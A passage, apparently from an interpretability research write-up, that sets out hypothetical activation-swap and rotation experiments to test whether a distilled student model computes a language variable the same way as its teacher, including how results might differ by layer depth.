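| Prompt restored, then one prompt shift subtracted | any harm disappears | harm remains | harm disappears only in matched students |

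The second view makes no firm prediction about matched students. A stronger form implies that their match should not hold on new kinds of question, or should have no effect on their answers. A crosscoder trained on the base model, teacher and student would also allow a comparison of individual features.

Suppose copying the language coordinates from the teacher into the base model produces French 90% of the time, and copying them from a student trained on outputs does so 80% of the time. If the student's scaled error is also close to the reworded prompt's, the results favour the first view. Suppose instead that copying the student's coordinates produces French only 5% of the time, but copying its full hidden state does so 85% of the time. The student then has a usable signal for French that is not in the teacher's coordinates. If both seeds give this result, comparing the matched students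 would distinguish the second view from the third.

After a failed swap, researchers could fit a new rotation on the student. If they find a language variable that also works on cooking and code, the student may use the same algorithm with its variables in different places. This is weaker evidence than success with the frozen rotation, because the new search has more freedom. Using the same algorithm in different places is also not a shared computation in the full sense, which requires the same components.

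The results may also differ by depth. The student could fail every test up to layer 11 and pass them all from layer 12, well before the answer is settled. The two runs would then produce the language variable differently but use it in much the same way, so the first view would be right about the later layers and the second about the earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues' translation model suggests that this is plausible, since it stored its rules just before the layers that had previously read them from the context.
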